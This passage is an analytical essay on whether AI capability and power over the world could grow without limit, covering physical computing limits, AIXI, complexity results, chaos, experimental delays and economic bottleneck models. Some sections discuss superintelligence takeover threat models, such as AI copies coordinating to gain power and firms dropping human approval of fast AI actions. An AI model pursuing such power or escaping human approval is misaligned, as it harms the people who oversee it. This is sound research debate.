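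He gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would reach about 1,300 times its starting level after a year and would still be finite at every later date. Someone who knew only the standard equation would mistake this pattern for a sign of an approaching singularity.

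Data can still rule out low ceilings on capability, just as a sprinter's record shows that humans can run at least that fast. Data on generation times would also help show how fast an explosion could go, and Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report these times. But any argument about whether capability has a ceiling must rest on a theory of what sets the limit, such as the laws of physics.

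## Limits set by physics, mathematics and unpredictability

Every computer is a physical object, so physicists can calculate limits on its performance without knowing its design. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* starts from a few constants of nature, including the speed of light (c), the reduced Planck constant (ħ), which sets the scale of quantum effects, and Boltzmann's constant (k), which links temperature to energy. Such limits apply to a superintelligence as much as to a pocket calculator. Four of these limits come up most often.

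| Limit | Formula or number | What it restricts | When it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | c ≈ 3 × 10⁸ metres a second | How fast information travels | Always, as far as anyone knows |
| Landauer's principle | At least kT ln 2 joules per bit | The energy cost of erasing information | When a computer at temperature T erases a bit |
| Bremermann's limit | Mc²/h, about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram | Processing speed | For an isolated system of mass M |
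| Bekenstein bound | 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits | How much information a system can hold | For a system of energy E inside a sphere of radius R, if its own gravity is weak |

The speed of light constrains large machines the most. A signal takes at least 67 milliseconds to travel along the Earth's surface to the opposite side. If a computer surrounded the Sun at the Earth's distance, a signal would take more than 16 minutes to cross it. Each part could still compute quickly, but results from distant parts would arrive slowly.

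Hans Bremermann proposed in 1962 that a computer of mass M can process at most Mc²/h bits a second, where Mc² is the energy contained in the mass and h is Planck's constant, equal to 2πħ. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) points out that this limit assumes an isolated system, and Lloyd reports that critics found mistakes in the reasoning behind it. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin later gave the idea a firmer basis by showing that a quantum system with average energy E needs at least πħ/(2E) seconds to change into a clearly different state. A computer can therefore perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations a second. For one kilogram, that is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, four times Bremermann's figure.

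Splitting the work doesn't raise this total. If a computer divides its energy among a million parts, each part runs a million times more slowly. A million copies of an AI sharing a fixed amount of energy can therefore perform no more operations in total than a single copy using all of it.

Real laptops fall far short because, according to Lloyd, nearly all their energy is locked up in the mass of their particles and they use billions of electrons to store one bit. *Bremermann's limit in cGh-physics* (2009) argues that gravity also limits any processor that works one step at a time to about 10⁴³ bits a second, whatever its mass. This proposed limit is less certain than the others because physicists have no accepted theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics.

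The Bekenstein bound is also high. One kilogram of matter in a ball with a radius of 10 centimetres could hold at most about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits, and the bound rises with a system's radius and energy. Similarly, the speed limits allow only a finite amount of computing from a finite supply of matter and energy, but they set no overall ceiling if the supply can keep growing.

*Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* argues that once computers reach the fundamental limits, no human ingenuity could produce a faster one. That conclusion is only as certain as the physics behind it. A superintelligence might discover new physics, but it could escape these limits only if it found that relativity, quantum mechanics or thermodynamics fails in a way that a computer could exploit.

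### One gigawatt and the Sun

Landauer's principle is the easiest of the four to compare with today's machines. At 300 kelvin (27 °C), erasing a bit takes at least 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 joules, or about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A one-gigawatt data centre uses 10⁹ joules a second, so it could erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. The Sun's whole output, about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, would raise that maximum to about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷.

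Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, draws about 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Ignoring cooling, a gigawatt would power 1.4 million of these chips, which together would perform 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second. If each operation erases a thousand bits, which is only a rough guess, the chips would erase 1.4 × 10²⁴ bits a second. Landauer's limit allows about 250,000 times as many for the same power. Newer chips are more efficient, but most of the gap remains.

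Exponential growth would reach this limit sooner than its size suggests. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the computing used for the largest AI training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Starting from that gigawatt of H100s, growth at the same rate would reach the limit for the Sun's entire output in about 38 years. Nobody expects the trend to last that long, but the calculation shows that even an enormous limit would end growth at the present pace within a few decades.

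Landauer's principle applies only to steps that lose information, so reversible steps can avoid its limit. A NOT gate is reversible because it turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can always be recovered from its output. An AND gate loses information because three different pairs of inputs all give 0. John von Neumann had guessed that every logical operation must dissipate kT ln 2 of energy. Lloyd explains that this was wrong, and that Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could do any calculation with reversible steps alone.

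A reversible computer powered by the Sun could in principle exceed 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ operations a second. In practice it would still have to discard information to correct errors, and the Margolus–Levitin limit would still limit its speed. Cooling the computer would help less. Erasing information at 3 kelvin takes a hundredth of the energy needed at room temperature, but on Earth even a perfect refrigerator would use as much energy as the cooling saved.

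Switching speed could also improve. Kundu reports in *Researchers built a switch 1,000 times faster than today's AI chips* that researchers at the University of Tokyo have flipped a magnetic bit with a pulse lasting 40 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The Margolus–Levitin formula would allow a switch with as little energy as one Landauer erasure to flip about 700 times faster than that. Kundu cautions that the computer's other components would remain a bottleneck.

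### The best possible program

A limit on computing implies a limit on intelligence, as the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains in a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, transcribed as *Is (Artificial) Intelligence Unbounded?*. There are only finitely many ways to arrange, say, 10⁴⁰ operations, so by any standard at least one arrangement must be the best. More operations might allow a better program, so this argument gives a fixed ceiling only if the resources within reach are finite. If they are, premise 1 is false and AI capability is bounded, though the argument doesn't show where the bound is.

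Christiano thinks there is also a best way to behave when computing is unlimited. Finding it would almost certainly involve simulating every universe the agent might be in, which no machine could finish. An agent called AIXI is a precise mathematical version of this ideal, and it is the theoretical ceiling that Legg studied in his thesis.

1. AIXI lists every environment that a computer program could simulate, and treats each as a hypothesis about the world.
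2. It gives simpler environments more weight. Each extra bit in the shortest program for an environment halves its weight, so a hypothesis that needs 20 bits starts with about a thousandth of the weight of one that needs 10.
3. As observations come in, it updates these weights by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities.
4. It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all the hypotheses that remain.

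Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence uses the same weights:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. V is the agent's expected reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum runs over all computable environments. Because the weights add up to at most 1, no agent can score above 1. This limit depends on the choice of scale, but the ranking of agents does not, and no agent ranks above AIXI.

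AIXI does best on average over all these environments, but another agent may beat it in a particular one. It also has to learn from experience. If a lock has a random 20-bit code and reveals only whether a guess is right, AIXI would need about 524,000 guesses on average, the same as anyone else who never repeats a guess.

No computer can run AIXI, because finding the shortest program for an environment is uncomputable. Genewein and colleagues note that computable programs can approximate AIXI from below and improve with more computing power. Brute-force versions need rapidly growing resources to make steady gains. AIXI also cannot include itself among its hypotheses, because it considers only computable environments and is not computable. A 2025 extension of the theory deals with agents that are part of the world they reason about.

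An average over every computable world may not be the right standard for machines that will operate in only one. A specialised program may do better at the tasks people care about. AIXI shows that general intelligence, in one well-defined sense, has an upper limit, but no one knows how close any machine people could build would come to it.

### Questions no program can always answer

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If such a program, H, existed, a programmer could use it to write another program, D. D would take the text of any program and use H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. D would then do the opposite, running forever if H's output was "stops" and stopping if it was "runs forever". H would therefore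 be wrong about what D does when given its own text.

The proof holds however fast or intelligent H is. Some programs are still easy to judge, such as one that counts to ten, which stops, or one that repeats a single instruction with no exit, which doesn't. A checker that may sometimes return "don't know" can be right whenever it gives an answer, and useful in most cases. Engineers can also avoid the problem by writing programs in a form that guarantees they stop.

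Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems set a related limit on proof. They apply to any consistent set of axioms that a program could list and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The first theorem implies that some arithmetical statement can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms, and the second that the axioms cannot prove their own consistency. A mathematician or an AI may add new axioms, but the enlarged system will also leave some statements undecided.

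Gödel's theorems seldom help determine whether a particular open problem can be solved. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, went unproved for 167 years. According to Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with an unreleased version of Claude. A proof had been possible all along but was hard to find.

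### Worst cases and typical cases

Many problems that a computer can solve in principle seem to take far too long in practice. Complexity theory studies how the amount of computation grows with the size of the problem. A standard example of such a problem is 3-SAT, where the task is to find true or false values for a set of variables that satisfy every condition in a list, and each condition involves at most three of the variables.

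With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, so each added variable doubles the work of trying them all. For 300 variables there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. If a computer had run on the Sun's entire output since the Big Bang and erased only one bit for each combination it tried, it would by now have tried every combination of about 215 variables.

Yet programs for this type of problem routinely solve industrial examples with hundreds of thousands of variables. They use patterns in the conditions to rule out huge numbers of combinations without trying them. Most limits in complexity theory concern the worst case, meaning the hardest example of each size, and Genewein and colleagues stress that good or approximate solutions often need far less computing. They make a similar point about chess, where brute-force search fails but a program that is good at selecting which moves to examine can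 beat any human.

Some problems, however, are hard even in typical cases. Designers of encryption look for problems that are hard in nearly every case for anyone without the key. A superintelligence that could plan delivery routes almost perfectly might still be unable to read a well-encrypted message, even though both tasks involve choosing from an enormous number of possibilities.

### Proved limits and believed limits

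Some limits on computing are theorems, while others are conjectures that nobody has refuted. People can easily confuse the two, as the Fourier transform shows. It converts a list of N samples, such as points in a sound recording, into the strengths of the frequencies they contain. The obvious method takes about N² steps. The fast Fourier transform, which engineers have used since the 1960s, takes about N log N, and for decades nobody found a fundamentally faster method.

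In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that take slightly fewer than N log N steps, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's post "The Mathocalypse". A second OpenAI paper, in November, proved that any exact linear circuit for the transform needs at least a constant times N√(log N) steps, according to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. The paper also gave a method whose number of steps grows as N times a power of log N, where the power can be as close to one-half as you like. It is still unknown whether a circuit can match the lower bound up to a constant factor.

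For about a million samples, N² is 1.1 trillion, N log N is 21 million, and N√(log N) is 4.7 million. These figures leave out constant factors, which may be large enough to make the new method slower on any real recording. The proof covers only linear circuits, in which each step computes a weighted sum of two earlier values, using fixed weights. An algorithm that gives approximate answers or exploits a recording with only a few frequencies may need less work.

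The exponential time hypothesis described another supposed limit. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that even the best algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables must take at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. Hundreds of studies relied on this hypothesis. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both used AI to disprove it in October 2026. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* explains that OpenAI's algorithm counts all the solutions in subexponential time, so for large enough n it takes fewer than 2^(δn) steps, however small δ is. Counting solutions is generally harder than finding one, so this result is stronger than was needed to disprove the hypothesis.

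If the running time were 2^√n, for example, a problem with 10,000 variables would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is far fewer but still too many for today's computers. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) notes that, in its paper, Anthropic does not promise faster solving in practice.

Other results that autumn confirmed limits. AI proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) describes as a limit on quantum computers. They cannot get an exponential speed-up on a problem without special structure, at least when speed is measured by how many times the computer reads its input. In matrix multiplication, the operation that dominates AI computing, OpenAI proved that the work for two n × n grids of numbers must grow at least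 as fast as n^2.25. A month earlier, its model had found algorithms that come arbitrarily close to that rate. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) describes those algorithms as not yet practical and is equally cautious about the new method for multiplying whole numbers, a result that few people had thought possible.

The matrix paper also contains a result that OpenAI did not announce, about checking a list for duplicates. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* explains that the number of logic gates needed must grow faster than the length of the list, by a factor of at least some small power of its logarithm. This bound is modest, but researchers had looked for one like it since the early 1970s, and all known bounds for comparable problems on general circuits had grown only in proportion to the input.

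Complexity theorists had therefore proved very little about what ordinary computers cannot do quickly, despite strong beliefs about it. The most important of these beliefs, still unproved, is that P differs from NP, which roughly means that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that Or Zamir, one of the researchers who noticed the hidden result, told New Scientist that the chance of anyone ever settling the question might have risen from 1% to 5%.

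### Chaos

In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the present grows exponentially into a large error about the future. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives a formula for how far ahead a forecast can stay useful:

T = (1/λ) × ln(δ/Cε)

Here ε is the initial error, δ is the largest acceptable error, λ is the rate at which errors grow, and C is a constant that depends on the system. Suppose a weather forecaster's temperature error doubles every two days and C is 1. The initial error is a thousandth of a degree, and the largest acceptable error is one degree.

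| Day | Error (°C) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.004 |
| 8 | 0.016 |
| 12 | 0.064 |
| 16 | 0.256 |
| 20 | 1.024 |

The forecast becomes useless after about 20 days. Thermometers a thousand times more accurate would extend it to 40 days, and another thousandfold improvement would extend it to 60. A forecast one year ahead would need an initial error of about 10⁻⁵⁵ degrees, far below anything an instrument could measure. More intelligence could improve the measurements and the model, but each additional 20 days would still require a thousandfold gain in accuracy.

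Ganguly combines chaos with Gödel's theorems and the halting problem to argue that no AI can work out its own forecasting horizon in every possible chaotic environment. This is another worst-case result, and an AI could still estimate how far ahead its forecasts are useful the way meteorologists do, by comparing thousands of past forecasts with what happened.

Chaos limits some kinds of prediction much more than others. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. An agent that can act on a system also has less need for long forecasts. A cyclist stays upright by correcting small errors as they arise, without predicting every wobble. Similarly, an AI that could measure a system often and push it in the right direction might control it without being able to predict its distant future.

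### Experiments in real time

Some things can be learned only by waiting for events to happen. Genewein and colleagues point out that experiments on organisms, economies and societies can go no faster than the processes they study, unless someone can simulate those processes accurately enough. For example, directly testing how many patients survive for five years after a treatment takes five years. For an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, that wait would be like 5,000 years of human thought.

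Intelligence helps scientists choose which experiments to run. An error-free yes-or-no test provides at most one bit of information, so finding the right answer among a million equally likely hypotheses takes at least 20 tests. If each test takes a year and depends on the result of the last, the search takes 20 years. If a scientist can choose all 20 tests in advance and run them at the same time, it takes one year. Choosing the tests well could therefore save 19 years, but even the most intelligent scientist would have to wait a year for the first results before knowing the answer.

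In *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, Patel gives a historical example of slow feedback. Copernicus's theory that the planets move in circles around the Sun made less accurate predictions than Ptolemy's older Earth-centred theory, so anyone judging by immediate results would have kept Ptolemy's. Patel observes that confirming a correct idea can take decades or even millennia. A superintelligence might have realised much sooner than Kepler that the orbits aren't circles, but somebody would still have had to make the better observations he used.

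A computer can check a mathematical proof without experiments, but physics needs them to choose between theories that are equally consistent on paper, as Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues. AI could still speed up physics a great deal by finding tests in existing data, though it is hard to know in advance how much remains to be found there.

### Neither all-knowing nor all-powerful

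Genewein and colleagues conclude from limits like these that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. They add that some logically possible arrangements of matter are physically impossible with finite space and energy, and that even the physically possible ones take time and resources to build. The *Superintelligence FAQ* attributed the phrase "something approaching absolute power" to Shane Legg, who is one of these colleagues.

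They also concede that these limits can seldom be used to determine whether a superintelligence could perform a particular feat, such as curing ageing, simulating a full human brain, or restoring the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics permits human-level thinking on that much power. But Landauer's principle doesn't determine whether anyone could measure a living brain in enough detail to copy it. Ageing may have a few causes that medicine can reverse, or hundreds that interact, and nobody yet understands the biology well enough to know which.

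A few feats are impossible if current theories are right. A superintelligence could not send a message faster than light or write a program that solves the halting problem. It could not break a one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a secret random key of the same length and never reuses the key. Without the key, every possible message of that length fits the coded text equally well, so the text gives no clue about which one was sent. This limit applies to every message encrypted this way, not just the hardest cases.

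These limits don't make a superintelligence safe, because finite capabilities can still be dangerous. As Yudkowsky has remarked, a supernova is only finitely hot. If matching one human brain took 10¹⁸ bit erasures a second, a one-gigawatt data centre operating at Landauer's limit could match 350 billion brains, more than forty times the number of people alive. Even at a thousandth of that efficiency, it could do the mental work of 350 million people.

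The reply is weaker against the limits on prediction and experiment, which apply at a much more ordinary scale. They could delay a plan to cure or cause a disease if it depended on new biology or on the reactions of millions of people. They would do little to delay an attack that used only existing knowledge and equipment.

Limits that are believed but not proven are riskier to rely on for protection, because AI is now refuting some of them. When OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, one of the first questions Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, asked the company was whether the result affected encryption. According to Tamindir, OpenAI had checked and was reasonably confident that it did not.

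## Does more intelligence mean more power over the world?

Premise 2 of the four-step argument is that capability leads to power. The usual evidence is the power humans have over other animals. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet wild chimpanzees survive only where people leave them room, and the main difference between the two species is mental. On this view, a machine much more intelligent than people should gain a similar advantage over them.

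Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the comparison to support the warning in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they don't claim that power rises in step with intelligence. On the book's website, in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, they concede that greater intelligence "may not always translate directly into greater power" and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But they argue that a plateau need not fall near the human level, and that human intelligence put people on the Moon despite its many limitations.

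That reply assumes much less than premise 2. A superintelligence would be dangerous once its power passed the level at which people could no longer resist it, even if power does not grow without bound as intelligence increases.

The comparison with chimpanzees also shows how slowly intelligence can turn into power. People have existed for about 300,000 years, and for most of that time they were few and lived by hunting and gathering. Farming began about 12,000 years ago and steam-powered industry less than 300 years ago, and neither seems to have followed a jump in inborn intelligence. Instead, people inherited a growing stock of crops, tools, writing and institutions from earlier generations. An AI could skip much of the wait because it would start with most of the written part of that stock, though not with the mines, factories and ports.

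### Copies, speed and unfamiliar methods

Machines also have advantages that no person has had. Training a second surgeon takes as long as training the first, but a company can copy a trained AI model onto as many computers as it can afford. Machines can also think faster than people. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay defending worries about AI, discusses what Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence, which may reason no better than the cleverest people but does so orders of magnitude faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would do nearly three years of thinking in a day.

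Another argument is that a superintelligence could find methods that people have not imagined. In 1900, nobody listing ways to destroy a city would have included nuclear fission, which was not discovered until 1938. Listing known defences doesn't rebut this argument, because they may not work against methods nobody has thought of. But the existence of undiscovered methods doesn't imply that they are unlimited. Putting a new idea to use can also take years and many people. Physicists understood the principle of a fission bomb by 1939, but building one took until 1945 and required more than 100,000 workers.

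The essay grants that raw materials could be the main limit on a young AI, because the physical world is slow, but then assumes that the AI gets what it needs through "some unspecified general villainy". That assumption is reasonable in an essay about cognition, but it takes for granted much of what a defense of premise 2 has to show.

### Authority and trust

If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, as Legg and Hutter define it, then premise 2 is nearly true by definition. Patel (2026) points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived by that definition. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most intelligent people don't run the world. Patel thinks power comes more from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work together.

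Patel adds that intelligence does more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but a country with many people like him built a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, and finds this more plausible than a single AI outwitting humanity.

One reader replied that an AI could form such a group by itself. Thousands of nearly identical copies with the same goals would not need to win one another's trust, and they could combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's understanding of people. This is a good answer to the point about individuals, but it doesn't explain how the copies would get authority over people and machines outside their own computers, though businesses that hand decisions to AI are already granting some of it.

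The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar distinction central to their view of AI as a "normal" technology. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that AI's effects depend on power, not intelligence. People have always gained power through tools, so they think an AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them.

A capable model also has to become a useful product, and organisations then have to change how they work. Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on his work with Kapoor, use radiology as an example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Forecasts now show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan says this doesn't seem to be because radiologists still beat AI at some known skill.

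Slow adoption protects against a sudden shift in power only while people decide what to adopt. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison also works best when people can keep up with the AI helping them. If an AI works a thousand times faster than the person who approves its actions, approval becomes the slowest step, and a firm in a hurry has a reason to drop it.

### How much room there is above people

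More intelligence can bring more power only at tasks where people fall well short of the best possible performance. Narayanan's slides list three kinds of limits on human performance. People cannot calculate enough in chess, but machines can. Writing is limited by the nature of the task, and medical research by a lack of knowledge. He and Kapoor think most tasks are unlike chess.

Some tasks leave almost no room for improvement. Heninger and Johnson, in *The Power of Intelligence*, mention noughts and crosses, which people already play almost perfectly. Chaotic systems such as the weather are at the other extreme, because even a superintelligence could not predict them far ahead. They conclude that unbounded cognitive ability does not imply unbounded skill in dealing with the world.

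Chollet has suggested that intelligence has an optimum. Noahpinion quotes him as saying that raising intelligence is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller, so after a point any improvement is marginal. Even if he is right, a machine that reasoned no better than a person could still have more memory, think faster and be copied many times.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests, which matters more for power but is harder to test. If AI gained a clear and lasting lead over the best human teams at forecasting, that would show that the limit on accuracy is higher than they think.

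### Kelly's "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly (2017), a co-founder of the magazine Wired, lists "Intelligence can be expanded without limit" in *The AI Cargo Cult* as one of five assumptions for which he sees no evidence. He writes that temperature, speed, space and time are all finite, so reason is probably finite too. He then asks why the limit could not be at our level or slightly above it.

The first half of this agrees with what physics implies about finite resources. The second half is only a question, and there is evidence that the answer is no. *There are no free lunches* lists constraints on the human brain that have nothing to do with the limits of thought. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, the brain has to run on the energy an animal can spare, and human neurons are already close to the size at which random misfiring would swamp their signals. Computers don't have these constraints,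 though they have others. Kelly also wrote that AIs were not getting twice as smart even every ten years, which now looks wrong.

His objection to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back, has lasted better. He argues that no one, however clever, could work out how cells age by reading everything already published, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Experiments on living things take calendar time. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

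Intelligence can get far more out of existing data than people have managed so far, but how much more depends on what the data contain. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used existing observations of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet ought to be, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that spot on the first night they looked. His reasoning supplied nearly all of the discovery, but it relied on those earlier observations and still took a telescope to confirm. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, can replace months of laboratory work on a protein, but it learned from shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

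Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that planning also has limits, because so many variables interact in the real world that no physical computer could evaluate every possible outcome of an action. Even 100 yes-or-no facts can combine in about 10³⁰ ways. He connects this difficulty to the frame problem in AI research. He concludes that no machine could calculate the best way to pursue a goal across the whole world, which the superintelligences in some extinction scenarios seem to do.

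The argument rules out perfect planning, but generals have won wars without listing every possible outcome. Heylighen himself says that language models learn from human writing which considerations are relevant. A machine with that ability could plan much better than its opponents without examining all 10³⁰ combinations.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

It is more useful to ask how much extra intelligence helps with a given task, and how soon, than to ask whether intelligence brings power. Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes framing this question in terms of marginal returns, which economists define as the extra output from adding a little more of one input while everything else stays the same. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes,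 where hiring more pilots doesn't help much. Similarly, once intelligence is plentiful, other factors limit what can be done.

Economists had already built models of this kind. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) starts from William Baumol's "cost disease". Industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while those that are hard to improve expand. Growth then depends increasingly on whatever is essential and hard to improve. Research also has essential steps that are hard to improve. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* uses the chapter to argue that bottlenecks can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates the production of ideas.

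Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the scarce tasks "weak links". In the simplest version of their model, total output Y depends on the output Yᵢ of each task i:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. In this model, σ is below 1, so the exponent inside the sum is negative. A task with infinite output adds zero to the sum, so the tasks with finite output determine the total.

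With σ at one-half and two equally weighted kinds of task, the formula becomes

Y = 1/(0.5/A + 0.5/B)

Let output be 1/(0.5/A + 0.5/B), where A is the thinking that AI can do and B is everything else the work needs, such as materials, machinery, experiments and permission. If A and B are both 1, output is 1. If A becomes infinite while B stays at 1, 0.5/A falls to zero and output rises only to 1/0.5 = 2, double what it was.

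| A | Output if B stays at 1 | Output if B rises as the square root of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 2.67 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 18.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 198 |
| Infinite | 2 | No limit |

The ceiling is always twice B, so if AI can also raise B without limit, even much more slowly than A, there is no ceiling. Economists who expect bottlenecks and technologists who expect explosive growth mostly agree on this arithmetic, but they disagree about how far AI can raise B.

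The result also depends on σ. If σ were 2, AI's work could largely replace the other kind. Raising A to 100 with B still at 1 would then multiply output by about 30, and raising A further would increase output without limit. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, which supports a σ below 1, but the estimate comes from an economy in which machines could not do most mental work.

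The limit on income is even lower if only a small part of the economy's output becomes infinite. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, gives the example of software, which is about 2% of GDP. An infinite amount of it would make people only about 2% richer. With σ at one-half, income would be multiplied by 1/0.98. Doing an infinite amount of 90% of tasks by value would raise income tenfold, the limit in Thorstad's bottleneck example, and 99% would raise it a hundredfold. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from automating the last few tasks.

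Jones and Tonetti test the idea against American history. They estimate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth in private business up to 2023 would have been lost, even if machines had improved at their actual pace on the tasks they already did. The calculation uses the weak-links model, so it is not independent proof of weak links. It also requires data on which tasks firms automated each year, which Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic".

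Their forecasts range from economic growth of only 2.5% a year by 2075, if AI continues the broad pattern of the past, to infinite incomes in about 2060, if it makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry. Incomes become infinite only after machines have taken over the last weak links. That infinity is a mathematical singularity of the kind Ord warns about, and no real economy would reach it. But the forecast does show that a model known for its bottlenecks has no fixed limit once every task can be automated.

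### Whether AI can raise B

Critics of the model think AI will automate the last weak links sooner. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor notes that growth in Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040, but expects earlier automation to produce annual growth of at least 30% by then. At 13% an economy doubles in less than six years, and at 30% in less than three.

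Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, identifies the assumptions that matter in Jones and Tonetti's model. One is that new ideas come from a common stock, which nobody can direct at a particular bottleneck. In reality, companies would have strong reasons to do so. In the example above, where A is 100 and B is 1, a 1% rise in B adds a hundred times as much to output as a 1% rise in A. Coey also suggests adding a third kind of worker, digital labour, whose numbers grow with investment. This would relieve the model's main drag on growth, the slow improvement in human labour. He admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building the models.

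Amodei takes a position between the two camps. He expects other factors to severely limit what intelligence can do at first, but he expects AI to find more and more ways around them, except for physical laws. He also thinks AI's ability to build better AI will matter less than people imagine, because these factors will limit what the better AI can do.

Several readers on the forum LessWrong found this too cautious. One pointed out that AI could put more intellectual work into a problem than civilisation has ever spent on any topic, so it is hard to be confident that a bottleneck can't be avoided. Another thought that humanlike robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold. A third imagined multiplying energy production by 10¹⁵, which would require about fifty times the Sun's output.

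B includes several things, and AI could raise some of them further than others. Robots could do physical labour and build more robots, so a forecast that holds this part of B near its historical path is probably too low. Laws and customs can change, but people set the pace unless an AI ignores them. Some waiting for experiments is unavoidable. The matter and energy available can increase a great deal, but if the supply within reach is finite, B has a ceiling and so does power, though nobody knows how high it is. In that case, Premise 2 would be false if "without limit" means unbounded.

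### Mathematics, medicine and the laboratory

AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the results, because both producing and checking them then run at machine speed. For example, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, both in autumn 2026, needed no laboratory.

Software has the same advantage when there is a clear test. An AI that rewrites a program can run the tests after every change and quickly find out whether the new version still works. Coey thinks AI is already becoming roughly like a digital worker in software engineering.

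The pace of medicine is limited by the time it takes to test treatments on patients. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, but it still has to test the drug on people. Those trials would take years even if the AI had designed the drug in a second.

Choosing better drugs to test could still help a great deal, even if each trial took just as long. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI picked only drugs that worked, the same number of trials would yield about ten times as many treatments. Better selection couldn't increase that yield any further, so faster progress would then require more trials, quicker trials or new ways to show that a drug works.

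The same thing could happen in any science that depends on experiments. If AI makes it easier to come up with hypotheses, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

Laboratories might then test more ideas than before and still fall further behind, because new ideas would arrive even faster. The weak-link model predicts this when A rises faster than B. Amodei's account also implies it in the early stages, before AI has done much to speed up the laboratories, so a growing backlog of untested ideas would not be evidence for one account over the other.

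### Breaking a weak link

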